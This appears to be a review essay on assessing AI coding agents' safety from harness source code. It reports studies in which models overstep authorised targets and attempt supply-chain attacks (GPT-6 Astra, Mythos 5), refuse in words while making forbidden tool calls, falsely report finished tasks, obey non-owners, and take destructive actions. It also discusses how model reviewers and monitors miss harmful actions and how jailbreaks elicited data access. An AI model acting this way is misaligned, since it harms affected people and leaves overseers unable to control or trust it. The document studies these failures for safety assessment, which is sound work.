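| VirusTotal | Known malware and files or links with a bad reputation | 7.75% | 72.8% |
| Static analysis | Risky patterns in code and text | 6.57% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | Instructions or permissions that give an agent risky powers | 48.71% | 6.8% |

SkillSpector gave its maximum risk score, 100, to a skill that copies a user's meeting notes to local files, using the login from an app on the user's computer. The registry judged it clean because the skill openly describes what it does. SkillSpector was right that the skill uses a sensitive login, and the registry may well have been right that users would accept this. A disagreement like this isn't evidence that either made a mistake.

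The study therefore can't provide an error rate for any of the scanners. The registry's verdicts can't serve as an answer key either, because a language model produced them based partly on the three scanners' results. Some of the researchers work for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector, and others for the OpenClaw Foundation. The figures do show that "passed a security scan" means very little without the name of the scanner. Someone comparing two agents' skill collections could reverse the ranking by switching from VirusTotal to SkillSpector.

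### Old scanners on newer code

A scanner's accuracy may also depend on when people wrote the code it reads. Tang and colleagues tested seven fixed set-ups: three releases of CodeQL, three of the scanner Infer, and one version of Semgrep. Their 20,000 cases came from 1,116 C and C++ projects, with 1,000 vulnerable and 1,000 repaired cases for each year from 2016 to 2025. They also compared pairs of years using the same projects in the same proportions, to avoid mistaking a change of projects for a change over time.

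The researchers scored each set-up by F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, and compared scores on code from different years. CodeQL's 2024 release scored lower on average on the later year's code, by up to 0.16, whether the two years were one apart or nine. Two of the Infer releases did better on later code at every gap, and Semgrep changed little at most gaps. Scanners therefore do not lose accuracy at any general rate. Much of the code was older than the scanners, so these comparisons mostly show sensitivity to the age of code. Where the researchers could test older set-ups on code written after their release, those set-ups did get worse.

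A higher F1 score didn't mean that a scanner was better at telling vulnerable code from repaired code. CodeQL's F1 score rose from 0.12 for the 2021 release to 0.29 for the 2026 release because the newer release raised more alerts on both kinds of code. AUROC measures how well a scanner separates the two, with 0.5 being no better than guessing, and all seven set-ups scored between 0.495 and 0.526.

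These results may not transfer directly to agents, most of which are written in TypeScript, Python or Rust. They also depend on treating the repaired code as flawless, though it might contain other flaws that a scanner correctly reported. Still, if two releases of an agent are scanned with different releases of a scanner, a change in the number of alerts can't be attributed to the agent.

### When human readers disagree

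Careful code readers also make mistakes. Some of these can be found by comparing studies of the same agents. For example, Rombaut's study and the one by Barbaste and colleagues both cover Codex, Gemini CLI and four other agents. When two studies disagree, the code may have changed between their snapshots, they may define a feature differently, or one may be wrong.

Barbaste and colleagues acknowledge that the April edition of their study misidentified the language used for Codex's policy rules. This matters for safety because the language limits what a rule can express. They also report that three of the April edition's observations needed substantive revision by July, but this isn't a count of errors, since the agents had changed in the meantime. Most studies of agent code have no second edition in which a mistake like this could come to light.

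Rombaut lists Gemini CLI as having no isolation, while the July study lists it as having native sandboxing. The two studies read different snapshots, so Google could have added the sandbox in between. They may also have counted differently, in which case both entries could be correct for the same code. Rombaut's category concerns where an agent executes commands, so he may have recorded only the default behavior, whereas the July study includes sandboxes that users have to turn on, such as the one in Claude Code.

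It is unclear why the two readings disagree. Rombaut identifies the exact commit he read, so a third reader could find out by checking Gemini CLI at that commit. If the code has no sandbox, the readings differ because of their dates. If it has a sandbox that is off by default, they probably differ because they define having a sandbox differently. If the sandbox is on by default, Rombaut made a mistake.

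The studies also differ on Guardian, Codex's model reviewer. Rombaut described it in April, but the other study's April edition reported no such reviewer. A difference in definition is less likely here, because a separate session that approves commands is fairly easy to recognize. The two teams may have read different commits, or the other team may have missed Guardian. This disagreement is also unresolved. If the other team missed it, comparing their April and July editions would make Guardian look like a new safeguard when it already existed in April.

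Three cases are too few to estimate an error rate for human readers, but all three concern features that a safety comparison would rely on. An obvious precaution is to have a second person read the code independently, but this is harder for a sole author such as Rombaut.

A second reader may notice quite different problems. *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (Kwon, 2026) reports a small experiment in which a quality-assurance engineer and a language model reviewed the same five files from agent projects, most of them concerned with permissions. The engineer recorded eight problems. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, recorded 49 with one prompt and 47 with another, but it clearly identified only two of the engineer's eight with the first prompt and none with the second. When Kwon repeated the test in separate sessions, the model matched roughly a fifth to a quarter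 of the engineer's findings with each prompt. The engineer wasn't an expert programmer, so the eight problems are not a complete list of what was wrong with the files. The experiment is better evidence that reviewers' findings overlap very little than that either reviewer was accurate.

Lv and colleagues asked the language model Claude Opus 4.6, working alone, to find 20 publicly known flaws in one version of OpenClaw. In three attempts it found none, two and two. Their own tool found 15. It used the same model, but also mapped how the agent's components connect and tried suspected attacks on the running agent. More capable models have appeared since, so a model working alone may now do better.

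## Why code does not predict what the model will do

Even a correct reading of the code shows only which actions the harness permits, not which of them the model will take. If a test fails, the model could repair the faulty function or edit the test so that it always passes. Both are edits to a file in the workspace, so the permission check and the sandbox treat them alike.

The model's choice depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. For any context, the model uses them to compute a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software running the model picks a token according to those probabilities and repeats the process until the tool call is complete. A programmer can read an `if` statement in the harness and work out how it will handle a new command, but nobody can yet reliably predict a large model's behaviour by reading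 its weights. Even when a developer publishes the weights, finding out how the model responds to a situation requires running it in that situation. In their audit of OpenClaw, Zhang and colleagues leave out failures that depend on the model's judgement or weights.

A small chance of a bad choice can matter in a long task. If the model takes a harmful option with probability *q* at each of *k* independent choices, then

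P(at least one harmful action) = 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If a model had a 0.1% chance of making an unsafe choice at each tool call (an invented figure), the chance of at least one unsafe choice in 300 calls would be about 26%. This calculation is only a rough guide because it treats the choices as independent, while in practice each one changes the context for the next. The code may limit the number of calls, but estimating the chance of an unsafe choice requires testing the model.

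### What a safety instruction achieves

Many harnesses include safety instructions in the system prompt, such as "do not access personal data without permission". These instructions are good evidence of what the developer wanted. But the harness only adds them to the model's context and doesn't carry them out as it would a rule in its own code, so their effect depends on the model.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured how much the same instruction changes the behaviour of different models. They gave six models simulated tools in fields such as finance, law and pharmaceuticals, then asked for data the models were not supposed to retrieve. Most requests used a jailbreak, wording designed to get around a model's safety training. They ran each scenario with three system prompts: a neutral one, one with an added paragraph telling the model to check that an action was authorised,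 and one with an added paragraph encouraging it to use tools. The table gives the share of runs in which the model attempted no forbidden tool call.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety paragraph added | Tool-use paragraph added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |
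| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |

The safety paragraph helped every model, so finding one in a prompt is some evidence that the agent is safer. But the gain ranged from 15 percentage points for Claude to 42 for GPT-5.2, and even with the paragraph, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in 27% of runs. Someone who read the same prompt in two agents could not have predicted these results.

The paragraph encouraging tool use more than doubled DeepSeek's safe rate because, for some unknown reason, the model made fewer tool calls of every kind (1.8 per run instead of 3.4). Someone predicting the effect from the wording alone would have expected the opposite.

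A model that does nothing counts as safe, so these rates do not rank how well the models judge requests. Claude called no tools in 74% of its neutral runs. In neutral runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models was safe only 11% to 24% of the time. The data also come from two days in February 2026 and apply to the model versions tested then.

Developers can replace some prompt instructions with settings that the harness enforces. Barbaste and colleagues saw behavioural policy move from prompts into configuration between April and July 2026. Such a move lets a reader learn more from a rule, but only if harness code, not the model, applies the setting.

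### Refusing in text and acting anyway

Developers often publish how frequently a model refuses harmful requests in conversation. Even combined with a reading of the harness, that figure does not reliably show what an agent will do, because a model that refuses in text sometimes still makes the harmful tool calls. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's examples, a model replied that it had to follow data protection rules while calling the tools that retrieved and exported the protected data.

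Even with the safety paragraph, the six models produced 219 cases in which they refused in text but also attempted a forbidden call. Nearly half were in the legal scenarios, where mentions of privilege and confidentiality reliably prompted a refusal in words. The problem was worst for GPT-5.2 with the paragraph encouraging tool use, where it attempted a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs (79%) in which it refused in text. Claude did so in about 7% of its refusals under the same prompt.

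Cartagena and Teixeira scored the final text after all tool calls had finished, so some models may have fetched the data before declining to reveal it. Refusing at that point would still protect the data from the person asking, but it would be too late if the tool had deleted files or sent a payment. They scored the text by matching phrases such as "I cannot". The results agreed with those of a separate language-model judge 97.1% of the time, and most disagreements were refusals that the phrase matching had missed, so crude scoring doesn't seem to explain the main finding.

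### The same test with a different model

Changing only the model shows more clearly what the code leaves open. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, came close to doing this in September 2026 in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026). The researchers gave OpenAI models difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation. The instructions named the networks the model could attack, previous attempts had failed, and the internet seemed to be reachable by accident. The researchers recorded whether the model, without being asked, went outside its assigned targets and tried to get harmful code into an unrelated open-source project. Another language model simulated every response, so no action reached a real system.

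Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra carried out the full attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 never did, though it ran on fewer scenarios. According to press coverage, OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are meant to block such activity, were off for Astra. This does not seem to make the comparison unfair, because Souly and colleagues state that they ran all their evaluations without cyber safeguards. They also used the same simulator and the same kind of scenario for each model. Comparing the source code of the Astra and Sol set-ups would therefore have shown practically no difference.

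The match was not perfect. The simulator could respond differently on each run, and the 100 scenarios included the ten that had most often triggered the behavior in Astra during early testing. Including those ten probably had little effect on Astra's overall rate, which would be about 27% without them if the published rate weights all scenarios equally.

A harder problem is that a model may behave differently when it detects that its surroundings are artificial, which is called simulation awareness. Astra remarked on this more often than the older models did, and sometimes gave it as a reason for attacking. Some of the gap between the models may therefore reflect how they respond to a simulation. But Astra also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and some of the flaws it claimed to find in the simulation did not exist. The rates are better evidence that the models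 differ than of how often they would attack in deployment.

The same line of harness text affected models differently. When a model asked the user a question, the harness automatically replied with "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement". In the ten scenarios that provoked Astra most, it asked for permission in 82% of runs and treated this reply as permission in 44%. The two older models, Sol and GPT-5.5, never asked. Someone reading the code could reasonably consider the reply harmless, as it was for those two models.

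When the team added another sentence to the instructions, "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", full attacks by Astra in those ten scenarios fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. With so few runs, the true rate after the change could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%. The new sentence mostly restated what the original instructions implied, so someone reading the code would have had little reason to expect such a large change, or that some attacks would continue.

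OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models the other way. At Astra's launch, OpenAI reported a new test of whether models overstep their authorised targets when a task is difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in browsing and office work. OpenAI had a product to promote, but the results don't have to conflict, since the tests used different tasks. A behavioural test measures how likely an action is in the tasks and environments it includes, and a model can do better on one set and worse on another. Anyone quoting a rate should name the test and the model, particularly since a provider can replace the model without notice.

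### When the safety check is another model

Some safety checks are language models, such as Guardian, which reviews Codex's actions from a separate session. OpenHands can instead ask the agent's own model to rate the risk of each action it proposes, and use the rating to decide whether to consult the user. In both designs, the code shows when the check runs and what happens if it fails, but not how often its answer is wrong.

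In an invented example, an agent submits 10,000 actions for review, and 100 of them are harmful. A reviewer that misses 5% of the harmful actions and wrongly blocks 1% of the 9,900 harmless ones lets five harmful actions through and approves 9,806 actions in total, or 98.1%. A reviewer that misses half of the harmful actions and wrongly blocks the same share of harmless ones approves 98.5%. The approval rates are almost the same, although the second reviewer lets through ten times as many harmful actions. A published approval rate like Guardian's is therefore very weak evidence about safety.

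The number of harmful actions that get through also depends on the agent's model. If a new model proposed five times as many, 25 would pass instead of five, even with the same reviewer. Retries can also let more through. If the agent could reword a refused action and submit it up to five times, and the reviews were independent, the chance of approval would rise from 5% to 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 23%. A reader can at least check the code for a limit on retries.

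Adding a second reviewer seems like an obvious improvement. The chance that a harmful action passes both is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first missed)

If each reviewer misses 5% overall, the result depends on how much their mistakes overlap:

| Reviewers (invented rates) | Harmful actions that pass, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 5 |
| Two, with independent mistakes | 0.25 |
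| Two, where the second misses 60% of what the first missed | 3 |
| Two that miss exactly the same actions | 5 |

Two reviewers built on similar models may well make similar mistakes, since they may have learned from much of the same data and the same false explanation can mislead both. They may also receive the same incomplete summary of what the agent has done. The code shows that there are two reviewers, and perhaps which models it requests for them, but how often their mistakes overlap has to be measured.

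The nearest evidence comes from a real incident in July 2026. AISI was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models and 122 runs, when some of the models acted against real people and organisations outside the test. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, having described its targets as part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later recreated the situation in a simulation, reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They restarted the model from a summary of its work just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real, uninvolved person. They then either let it continue or asked it directly about the target and the rules.

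Once it had about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when the team let it continue the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. After the team added a section to the summary that explicitly prohibited the attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. An instruction in a summary may influence a model less than one in a system prompt, but long-running agents rely on summaries to preserve earlier instructions.

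These results give some support to using a separate reviewer, even one built on the same model. When asked directly, Mythos 5 often recognised harm that did not stop it during the task. A rating the model gives when it proposes an action might not have this advantage. The gap between answers and actions also depended on the question. It appeared in six of seven models when the team asked whether an attack would cause harm, but was clear in three when they asked only whether the target was real.

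Shared mistakes are also a concern. When the summary had fewer additions, Mythos 5 also answered the direct questions incorrectly more often, so a reviewer with the same information might have approved the attack. All the models tested gave some clearly invalid reasons for thinking the target was simulated. One was that the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers also keep. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that its own monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a separate incident, because the model's faulty reasoning appeared to justify what it did. These findings don't measure how often two reviewers miss the same action.

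Asking a model about its conduct afterwards also has limits. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) describes earlier AISI cyber tests in which models that had cheated often did not admit it when questioned, and called the cheating wrong less than half the time.

### Twenty researchers and six running agents

Benchmarks use scenarios written in advance. In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues instead had twenty AI researchers spend two weeks talking to six OpenClaw agents and trying to make them fail. Four of the agents ran Kimi K2.5 and two ran Claude Opus 4.6, and all six had email accounts, persistent memory and access to Discord.

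The team describes eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who did not own them, revealed sensitive information, used up computing resources without limit and passed unsafe practices to one another. Some reported that they had finished a task when the system's state showed they had not. In one case, a researcher asked Ash, an agent owned by someone else, to keep a password secret, and later to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After the researcher kept pressing and twice approved a drastic alternative, Ash reset its local email client and lost access to its mail, but did not reliably check that the secret was gone.

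The study did not ask anyone to predict the agents' behavior from the code, so we can only infer from the set-up what someone could have foreseen. The lab gave the agents unrestricted shell access, with administrator rights in some cases, and let them rewrite their own instructions. A reader who knew those settings could have predicted that destructive commands were possible and that an outsider's influence might outlast a conversation. OpenClaw's documentation also warns against giving untrusted people access through channels such as Discord, so the risk that agents would obey strangers was foreseeable. A reader could also have seen that the email tool was missing.

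These facts are not enough to predict that Ash would disable its email client to protect a stranger's secret, or which agents would falsely report success. With the same code and settings, Ash could have refused the request or consulted its owner.

Someone reading the code could also have overestimated how autonomously the agents would act. OpenClaw can wake an agent every 30 minutes to look for work and can run tasks on a schedule, but the agents rarely used these features without instructions from a person. Even an agent told to act on its own kept asking for guidance.

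The lab's settings were more permissive than OpenClaw's defaults, and the researchers were trying to cause failures, so the study can't show how common such failures are in ordinary use. Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to establish that the vulnerabilities exist, for which one example is enough. The team also didn't rerun the same cases while changing only the model, the harness or the settings, so the study doesn't show how much each contributed to the failures.

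### When the model's choice matters less

A strong reply is that a limit enforced outside the model holds whatever the model chooses. The attacks in AISI's simulation depended on what looked like an accidental internet connection. On a real test network with no route to the internet, neither Astra nor Sol could have attacked an outside project unless it first broke out of the network. The difference between their rates would then matter much less, and a reader could establish this from the network's configuration without testing either model.

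Cartagena and Teixeira tested a limit of this kind by rerunning their scenarios with software that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from tool results. With the neutral prompt, the share of runs in which a forbidden call led to personal data in the model's answer fell for all six models, by 6 percentage points for Claude and 31 for GLM-4.7. The models still attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, although the experiment could have missed a change smaller than about 10 points.

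In one run, Claude identified a request as a jailbreak and then tried to read four production passwords and keys anyway, reasoning that the access controls would determine whether the user had permission. The controls blocked the attempt, but without them the same calls would have succeeded.

A well-behaved model also can't make up for a faulty harness. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a harness that runs a skill's setup code before its permission check, so the damage may occur before the model has made any choice. Reading the code can reveal this kind of fault, but a behavioural test may miss it if no test task installs such a skill.

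How much an enforced limit reduces the need for testing depends on what the agent can still do within it. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* ran on isolated virtual machines, which kept them away from the researchers' computers. Ash, one of these agents, could still use its email client because it needed email to do its job.

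## Why proprietary agents are hard to assess this way

An outsider who wants to confirm an enforced limit by reading needs the code that enforces it, and the developers of most widely used agents keep that code private. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent general-purpose agents as of 31 December 2025. Twenty-three were fully closed. The developers of the other seven, including Codex and Gemini CLI, had published the harness or the framework it is built on.

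### Four kinds of closure

How much an outsider can learn about an agent depends on where it runs and which parts its developer has published.

| Kind of closure | Example | What an outsider can inspect | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hosted by the provider | ChatGPT Agent | Its answers, the actions it displays, the requests it sends to websites | The harness, the model, the settings and the machine it works on |
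| Closed program on the user's machine | Antigravity CLI | The program file, its configuration, the processes it starts, its network traffic | The readable source, the model, the provider's settings |
| Open client for a closed service | Codex CLI | The harness source at every published commit | The model and whatever the server supplies |
| Closed agent whose source once became public | Claude Code | The harness as it stood at one release | The source of later releases, the model, the provider's settings |

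ChatGPT Agent works in a virtual computer hosted by OpenAI. Staufer and colleagues record that its terminal runs in a sandbox with limited network access, but users cannot examine the sandbox. Website owners can verify which visits came from the agent, because it signs each web request cryptographically and they can check the signature against a published key. No other agent in the Index signed its requests, and six presented themselves to websites as something like an ordinary Chrome browser.

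An observer can learn much more from a closed program on a laptop, because the operating system handles every file it opens and every process it starts. Compiling source code usually removes the comments and many of the names that make it readable, but some traces remain. Barbaste and colleagues could tell from the release files of Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, that its developers wrote it in Rust, although xAI had published no source code. Watching a program run reveals only the paths it takes that time, so a permission check that applies to one rare command won't show up until someone triggers it.

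With an open client, the methods in the earlier sections can assess the harness but not what runs on the provider's servers. The same product can also be an open client in one setting and a hosted agent in another. Codex is an open client on a laptop but a hosted agent in OpenAI's cloud containers, and an assessor who reads the laptop sandbox's code learns little about those containers.

### The Claude Code snapshot

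Claude Code is normally closed-source. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that on 31 March 2026 the security researcher Chaofan Shou discovered a source map in release 2.1.88 on npm, a public software registry. A source map links a processed program back to its original files so that developers can trace errors. This one gave anyone who downloaded the package the full TypeScript source.

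Anthropic confirmed the exposure to *Fortune* and called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, reports that it included about 500,000 lines of code in roughly 1,900 files. The exposed code was the harness, not the model's weights. Anthropic had exposed the code of an early version of Claude Code in a similar way in February 2025.

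Copies appeared on GitHub within hours, and Anthropic responded with copyright notices. heise online's *Claude Code Leak* reports more than 8,100 takedown requests, but that is probably the number of repositories. According to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*, a repost of a PCMag article, GitHub first reported acting against a whole network of about 8,100 repositories, and Anthropic later reduced the request to one repository and 96 forks (copies linked to it).

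Barbaste and colleagues fixed the versions for their study in July, when users were installing Claude Code 2.1.206. If the March copy they read came from the exposed release, it was 118 version numbers behind. They mark the Claude Code entries in their tables as describing the March copy, and they don't accept Anthropic's change notes as evidence of what the newer source contains. They call this part of their study "the weakest link on reproducibility".

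The copy's age is one difficulty, and checking the findings is another. Anyone can check findings about the other ten agents against their official public histories. To check a finding about Claude Code, a second reader has to find a surviving copy, decide whether using it is lawful, and trust that nobody has altered it. Comparing several independently saved copies would help only with the last problem.

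The snapshot can still support claims about a specific date. For example, we can reasonably conclude from it that Claude Code's sandbox was optional in March 2026, but we would need newer evidence to say that it is optional now. Barbaste and colleagues suggest testing their architectural claims against the shipping program and against the Claude Agent SDK, a public package that offers Claude Code's tools and loop as a library.

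Claw Code is a community project that reimplemented Claude Code's architecture in Python and Rust after the exposure. Its public code is a more tempting substitute for Claude Code's, but a worse one, because its contributors wrote a new program. A check missing from Claw Code may be their own omission, and a check that works there may be faulty in Claude Code.

### When an open agent gets a closed successor

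Access to source code can also end. Google developed Gemini CLI in public under the Apache 2.0 licence, and it received about 105,000 GitHub stars. In May 2026, Google announced that it would replace Gemini CLI with Antigravity CLI, a closed-source program written in Go. On 18 June, it ended the Gemini CLI service for consumers, while companies with Gemini Code Assist licences kept access and updates. Barbaste and colleagues took this account from announcements and release notes, and say they didn't verify it in source code.

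Google can't withdraw the Gemini CLI code it has already published, because the licence allows anyone to keep, copy and modify it. Alibaba's Qwen Code, for example, is a modified version that runs on Alibaba's models. Anyone can therefore still settle the disagreement over whether Gemini CLI had a sandbox in the spring by checking the commit that Rombaut read. Two testers who disagreed about Antigravity CLI in the same way would have no source code to check.

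An accurate analysis of Gemini CLI's source code remains accurate, but fewer people can use the agent it describes. Consumers who move to Antigravity CLI may get the same sandbox and approval prompts, since Google had good reason to reuse its existing work. However, no one can confirm this from Gemini CLI's source code.

Codex and Mistral Vibe are the only two that remain of the three agents in the July study that large model providers developed in the open. A source-based comparison repeated over several years will probably lose some of its agents.

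### Documentation in place of code

When an agent's source code is closed, assessors can fall back on what the developer has published about it. The AI Agent Index is a good test of how much this can reveal, because its annotators used only public material such as documentation, websites, demos and papers. They recorded 45 fields of information for each agent, eight of them about safety, and ran no experiments on the agents' behavior.

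More than half of the safety fields (135 of 240) were empty. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and there was no information about third-party testing for 23. Developers documented a sandbox or a virtual machine for only nine. Staufer and colleagues count four agents with a system card (a developer's report on tests and risks) about the agent itself and not just its underlying model, but one of their case studies gives the number as two.

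The number of gaps varied between agents. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while the assistant Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had it in only one. Claude Code's source was also closed, so closed source and thin documentation are separate problems. Platforms on which companies build their own agents had the most gaps, with 66% of their safety fields empty, compared with 44% for chat-based agents.

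A full set of fields, however, means only that the annotators found something to write in each one; it doesn't measure how safe the agent is. Staufer and colleagues also list eight agents with known incidents or reported security concerns, including Claude Code and Manus. That list is hard to interpret too, because researchers look harder for flaws in popular products.

**An undocumented safeguard may exist.** A company may run internal tests and never publish them, or may keep a filter secret so that attackers can't study it. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed internal evaluations, as well as material in languages other than English and Mandarin. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The Index therefore uses "None found" when the annotators found no public information and "None" when they confirmed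 that there was nothing to find.

Source code can sometimes show whether an agent has a control that its documentation doesn't mention. Four agents in the Index acted autonomously but had no documented way for a user to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, n8n, HubSpot Breeze and IBM watsonx. MobileAgent and n8n publish their framework or harness, so anyone can look there for a stop control. For Breeze and watsonx, a prospective customer has to test the product or ask the company.

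**A documented safeguard may not work.** Even if it is present and correctly written, it can be easy to misconfigure. Soldani (2026) checked hundreds of pages of guidance in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* against Anthropic's documentation, but the book still included a sample company policy that didn't work as described. The policy turned on `allowManagedMcpServersOnly`, a setting whose name suggests that it blocks every outside tool server the company hasn't approved. Without a separate list of approved servers, the setting allows all of them. Soldani corrected this in the second edition.

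Hooks, the outside programs that can block an action, pose a similar problem. Soldani found that on most events, if a Claude Code hook crashes, the action goes ahead unless someone has set the hook to block on failure. A company could truthfully report that a hook reviews every command even if the hook is failing on each one.

Published descriptions of tests can also have too little detail to be useful. HubSpot names the firm that carried out a penetration test (a simulated attack) on Breeze but provides no methodology or results, so readers cannot tell how well Breeze did.

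### A browser prompt that left the documentation

The handbook also records a safeguard whose status became unclear when its description disappeared. Claude in Chrome lets Claude Code operate browser tabs with the user's logins, so a careless click could send a message or change an account. According to the first edition, which was checked against the documentation in August 2026, Claude could read pages freely in Plan mode (meant for planning before acting) but had to ask before clicking, typing or going to another page.

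By the November edition, Anthropic's page no longer contained this statement. It described prompts in Plan mode before Claude records an animation, opens a new tab, or makes a few related calls, but did not mention clicks or typing. Anthropic may have removed the prompts or only shortened the page, or the earlier description may have been wrong from the start. Soldani labels the point unverified and gives a check readers can run on their own installation.

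If the source were public, someone could compare the code at the two dates and probably answer the question in an afternoon. With a closed program, the local check is the best evidence available, and its result applies only to one version on one machine. The check also depends on someone noticing the deletion. In the eleven weeks between editions, Anthropic added 41 pages to its documentation and removed 29, leaving 203.

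Neither the November page nor notes from August can establish whether clicking needs approval. Someone who had read only the November page might conclude that it doesn't, and someone relying on the August notes would conclude that it does. An omission from a manual is even weaker evidence than an omission from a repository, because a repository at least contains the code that runs, while a manual contains what its writers thought users needed to know.

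Automated reading of documentation also introduces errors. Soldani reports that an AI-generated summary of the documentation wrongly described three features as nonexistent, including the `/sandbox` command. Anyone who fills in a comparison table by asking a model to summarise each agent's manual could therefore wrongly record that an agent has no sandbox. Soldani sensibly went back to the original text whenever it disagreed with the summary, but he worked alone and with AI help, and nobody independently repeated his checks.

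### Which agents the open-source studies describe

Rombaut excluded Claude Code, GitHub Copilot Workspace, Cursor's AI backend and Windsurf because he couldn't inspect their source. The 157 agents that Dai and colleagues examined were all open source. Percentages from either study therefore describe open agents, and would apply to agents in general only if open and closed agents were alike in what the study measured.

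Some simple arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose someone read the seven open agents in the Index and found that five had a sandbox on by default (an invented result). That is 71% of the agents read. Among all 30, the number could be anywhere from five, if no closed agent had one, to 28, if every closed agent did:

5/30 ≤ share of all agents with a default sandbox ≤ 28/30

The true share could be anywhere from 17% to 93%. All the uncertainty comes from the 23 agents whose code outsiders cannot read, so reading the other seven agents' code more carefully would not narrow the range.

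Coding agents are more open than the Index suggests. The Index leaves out products that only write code, and of 15 further coding agents listed by Barbaste and colleagues, eight were open and seven closed. But the closed ones included products from Google, GitHub, Amazon, xAI and Cursor, so a sample of open agents can still miss much of what people use. GitHub stars don't solve this problem, because they measure interest in a public repository, and an agent without one has no comparable figure.

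The direction of the bias isn't obvious. Large companies can afford security teams, and Staufer and colleagues found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft had the fullest safety reporting. But developers of public code know that strangers will read it, which may make them more careful.

An agent's purpose may matter more than either. Barbaste and colleagues point out that Rombaut's sample leans towards research systems built for benchmarks, such as Agentless and SWE-agent. Leaving out an approval prompt may be reasonable in a system that works through test problems overnight, when nobody is there to respond, but it may be a serious gap in a product for office workers. Including the Claude Code snapshot makes a sample more representative of what people install, but it adds only one closed agent, chosen by accident.

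### Arguments for keeping a harness closed

Competition is the most obvious reason to keep a harness private. The quality of a product like Claude Code comes partly from its harness, and Nolan notes that a competitor could use the exposed code to improve its own. Claw Code gathered around 100,000 GitHub stars within days, which gives this worry some support. Large sums are also involved, with SpaceX announcing a $60 billion acquisition of the company behind Cursor in June 2026.

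Keeping source code secret protects a company less than it seems to, though. OpenAI competes directly with Anthropic and develops Codex as open source. Competitors have also copied what they could see of Claude Code from outside. Codex adopted the exact names of Claude Code's hook events, and it can import a user's Claude Code sessions and settings.

A company could also publish only the parts that enforce safety. Claude Code's optional sandbox already comes from a reusable Anthropic package, so it is technically feasible to separate it from the rest of the harness. However, readers could then verify only the sandbox itself, not whether every command goes through it.

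The security argument against publishing code is that attackers can read it too. Roy Paz of the security company LayerX told *Fortune* that the exposed code could reveal how Anthropic's internal systems work, which might help capable attackers get around existing safeguards. The classic reply is Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

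Publishing the code does little to weaken enforced limits. An attacker who has read the Codex sandbox still can't write outside the permitted folders unless the sandbox has a flaw, and publication gives other people a chance to find that flaw first. Publishing a list of forbidden commands or a model reviewer's instructions is riskier, because an attacker can choose a command that isn't on the list or practice getting around the instructions. This is a reasonable argument for keeping those details private, but not for keeping the whole harness private.

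Determined attackers have the time to reverse-engineer a closed program, but someone comparing ten agents for an employer usually doesn't. Keeping the source code secret may therefore hinder assessors more than the attackers it is meant to stop.

A more modest objection is that publishing source code takes work. A company first has to remove passwords and internal addresses, check that it has the right to release every component, and decide who will answer the questions that follow. A small developer may prefer to spend that time on the product. But publishing the code doesn't oblige a company to accept outside contributions. A private review by one trusted firm would avoid most of the work, though everyone else would then have to trust that firm.

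### Testing a closed program from outside

A closed program on the user's machine can be tested in a way that largely removes the model from the question. If the program lets users choose the address of the model server, a tester can point it at a small server of their own that returns prepared tool calls. The test then has four steps:

1. The tester asks the agent for something harmless.
2. The substitute server replies with a call to write a file outside the project folder.
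3. The harness handles the call as if a real model had made it.
4. The tester records whether the harness asked for approval, whether the operating system refused the write, and whether the file exists.

This measures the harness directly, without waiting for a real model to misbehave. The tester can repeat it with different commands, settings and operating systems, and can watch whether the program starts a known sandboxing tool. A single successful forbidden write disproves a claimed limit, but repeated refusals don't prove the limit holds, because an untested command may still get around it. Reading the source is the best way to find such gaps.

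Trying the interface can also reveal gaps in the documentation. Soldani found that Claude Code accepts `ultracode` as an effort setting, although neither of the built-in help texts he checked lists it. This matters for oversight because the setting lets Claude start large groups of subagents with fewer checks beforehand. A licence may forbid reverse engineering, but this kind of test is ordinary use and needs no special tools.

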